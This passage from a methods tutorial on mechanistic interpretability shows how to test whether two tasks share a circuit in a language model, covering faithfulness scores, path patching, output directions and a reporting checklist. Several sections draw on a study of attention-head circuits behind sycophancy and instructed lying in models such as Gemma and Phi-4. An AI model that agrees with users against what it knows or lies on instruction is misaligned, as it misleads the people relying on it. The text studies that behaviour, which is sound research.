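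The score can be misleading if both tasks often need the same output. Copying and swapping give the same symbols everywhere except at the two ends of the string. Mondorf and colleagues measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's predictions matched the full model's. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swapping when they averaged over all positions, but only 0.01 when they counted just the positions where the two tasks need different symbols. For tasks with one-word answers, the equivalent check uses prompts on which the two tasks require different words.

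The choice of replacement averages matters here too. Mondorf and colleagues always inserted averages from the task on which they had found the circuit. Every copying prompt contains the instruction to copy, so averages from those prompts may preserve a signal to copy. The copy circuit kept copying when the prompt contained an instruction to swap, but some of that persistence could have come from the averages inserted in the ablated parts rather than from the circuit. Averages from the swapping prompts would have the opposite problem, because they could carry a signal to swap. Running the test with each set of averages would show how much the choice affects the result.

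A circuit can also do a task that the model normally does in some other way. Mondorf and colleagues found that the circuits for repeating and reversing got 6% and 0% on the echo task separately, but 78% when combined. The model may build echo from parts of those operations, or a large enough mixture of components could do things the model doesn't normally use them for.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) warn more generally that *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. As we saw, the indirect-object circuit can score 87% or nearly 150% depending on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Scores above 100% are especially suspect. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ablating every head in Phi-4 and then restoring one produced sycophantic answers 41% of the time, compared with 1% for the intact model. The restored head therefore produced sycophancy without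 matching the intact model's behaviour.

### Comparing the connections

Even if the same heads support both tasks, they may pass information to one another differently. Path patching can test this. The researcher changes one head's output only along the path to a particular later head, measures the effect on each task, and repeats this for every pair of shared heads. A connection that is strong on one task but weak or absent on the other is evidence against a shared mechanism.

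The sycophancy study did this for 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, including direct paths from heads to the logits. The effects on sycophancy and on judging facts correlated at 0.993. In Phi-4, a larger model from another company, the correlations among sycophancy, judging facts and lying on instruction were between 0.988 and 0.995. Patching every pair of heads took too much computation in the 70-billion-parameter models, so the evidence there covers only direct paths to the logits.

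These correlations are impressive, but a few strong connections can produce a high correlation by themselves. Suppose one connection has an effect of 10 on both tasks, and the other 274 have small, unrelated effects with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation would be about 0.993. A rank correlation, or a correlation computed without the strongest connections, would show whether the agreement extends beyond one or two connections.

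Backups can also distort the comparison, since patching a connection may have little effect on a task where something else can substitute for it. And two tasks can use the same connection to carry different information, but path patching wouldn't detect this difference if the effects were of similar size.

### Checking what a shared head reads and writes

To test whether a head has the same role on both tasks, the researcher has to examine its input and its output. For the output, we can take prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether a statement is true, and subtract the head's average output on one kind from its average on the other. If the differences for tasks A and B are the vectors $d_A$ and $d_B$, their similarity in direction is

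$$\cos(d_A, d_B) = \frac{d_A \cdot d_B}{\lVert d_A\rVert\,\lVert d_B\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity between the directions in which a head writes the distinction on two tasks is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, it was between 0.43 and 0.81 for sycophancy and lying, depending on the model. A classifier trained to detect wrong answers from activations on the sycophancy prompts was also tested on the lying prompts. It ranked a random pair of examples correctly 83–85% of the time in three models, but only 61% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Guessing would give 50%.

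The result was different for a third task, in which users stated opinions with no factual answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the same heads again ranked near the top, and the number common to all three tasks was at least 51 times what chance would give in each of five models. But the directions for opinions and facts were almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.14. Zeroing the common heads made Gemma-2-2B slightly more inclined to agree with opinions and Llama-3.3-70B slightly less. The overlap suggested one mechanism for all three tasks, but the test of what the heads write gives good reason to treat opinions separately.

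A head can do the same job on two tasks and still write in unrelated directions. A mover head that copies "Matthew" on one task and "blue" on another should write different vectors because it is copying different words. A better test for such a head is whether its output raises the logit of whatever word it attends to. Similar directions can also wrongly suggest a shared mechanism if both tasks end in the same answer words, since a head that only helps to produce "yes" would write much the same vector on both.

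Testing a head's input takes more than looking at where the head attends. Xu found that attention patterns were a poor guide to which heads a model needed. Heads with the mover pattern helped with indirect objects in OLMoE, but ablating the five clearest examples in Pythia 1B raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, which was within the range for random heads. The answer therefore did not depend on these five heads, even though they attended to the right name.

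Another of the tasks uses prompts such as "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". In Pythia 1B, Xu selected five heads that attended to the right city. Ablating them together raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and ablating each one alone also raised it. Four of the five attended mostly to the first token of the prompt and only secondarily to the city. Xu selected five heads in OLMo the same way and ablated them one at a time. Accuracy fell for three of them, rose for one, and barely changed for the last.

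Xu reports that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of the indirect-object prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. The prompts or the way of running them must differ in some important way. The discrepancy makes Xu's account of each model's circuit less certain, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between attention patterns and ablation.

A more direct test of what a head reads is to change only that information in the prompt. If a head reads a word's position on both tasks, moving the word should change the head's output on both, and replacing the word with another in the same position should not. A head that responds to the position on one task and to the word itself on the other has two roles, even if its attention pattern looks the same on both.

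### Predicting one task from the other

The most demanding test uses what we have learned on one task to predict the result of an experiment on the other. Suppose that both tasks now use the same pair of pointer and copier heads from the earlier example. On prompts with names, reversing the pointer's sign changes the right name's lead from 3 logits to −3. If the two heads do the same jobs on prompts with numbers, reversing the sign there should also change the right number's lead from 3 to −3. A lead of 0 would show that the intervention had hurt performance on the task, but not that the pointer controls which item the model copies.

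Before running the experiment, the researcher should write down the predicted direction and rough size of the effect. Predicting only that accuracy will fall is too weak, because almost any disruption can lower it. Merullo and colleagues' result is more convincing because they used what the inhibition heads did with names to improve the model's performance on the colour task.

Xu's results for OLMoE show how such a prediction could fail. Eight heads in that model mainly attend to the previous token. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points on choosing a later year, 58 on continuing sequences and 38 on matching people with cities, but raised it by 26 points on identifying indirect objects. Someone who had seen only the first three results might well have expected the heads to help with the fourth task too. Xu suggests that the first three tasks depend on moving information between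 positions in a way that identifying indirect objects doesn't, but Xu proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it still needs to be tested on other models.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* includes an experiment that comes closer to using one task to predict another. In two models trained to be less sycophantic, the researcher removed the direction associated with sycophancy from the residual stream. The models' gap between true and false statements on the lying task then fell by 18% in Mistral-7B and 54% in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the lying direction reduced sycophancy by 22% and 42%, respectively. The two tasks therefore seem to depend on some of the same information.

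The direction of the second effect is harder to explain. Zeroing the shared heads in the original Gemma-2-2B had increased sycophancy, so a prediction based on that result would have had the wrong sign. The two results don't contradict each other, because the interventions differed and the model had been trained further. But the mismatch makes the experiment stronger evidence for a connection between the tasks than for a particular account of how the heads produce the behaviour.

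A successful prediction can be trivial if the intervention comes so late in the model that the residual stream already contains the answer. A prediction can also fail because of a difference in scale, for example if the same signal needs to be twice as large on one task. Researchers can detect this by trying several intervention strengths on a separate set of prompts, as long as they fix the strength before the final test.

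### What to report

Sheng and Fu recommend that circuit studies state what was extracted, how the components were scored and selected, and which random baseline and controls the comparison used. For two sets of mean-ablated heads, a reader needs at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The templates, the number of prompts for each task, and how well the intact model does on them |
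| Metric | The exact formula, and whether another metric gives a similar ranking |
| Reference distribution | Which prompts supply the averages, how many there are, and whether each position has its own average |
| Cut-off | The rule, the size of each set, and the overlap at several other cut-offs |
| Ties | How many heads tied at the cut-off, and how the researcher chose among them |
| Chance overlap | The average for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, and how often they match the observed overlap |
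| Split-half overlap | The value for each task, using as many prompts as the cross-task comparison |
| Causal test | The intervention, its controls, and the result that would have counted against sharing |
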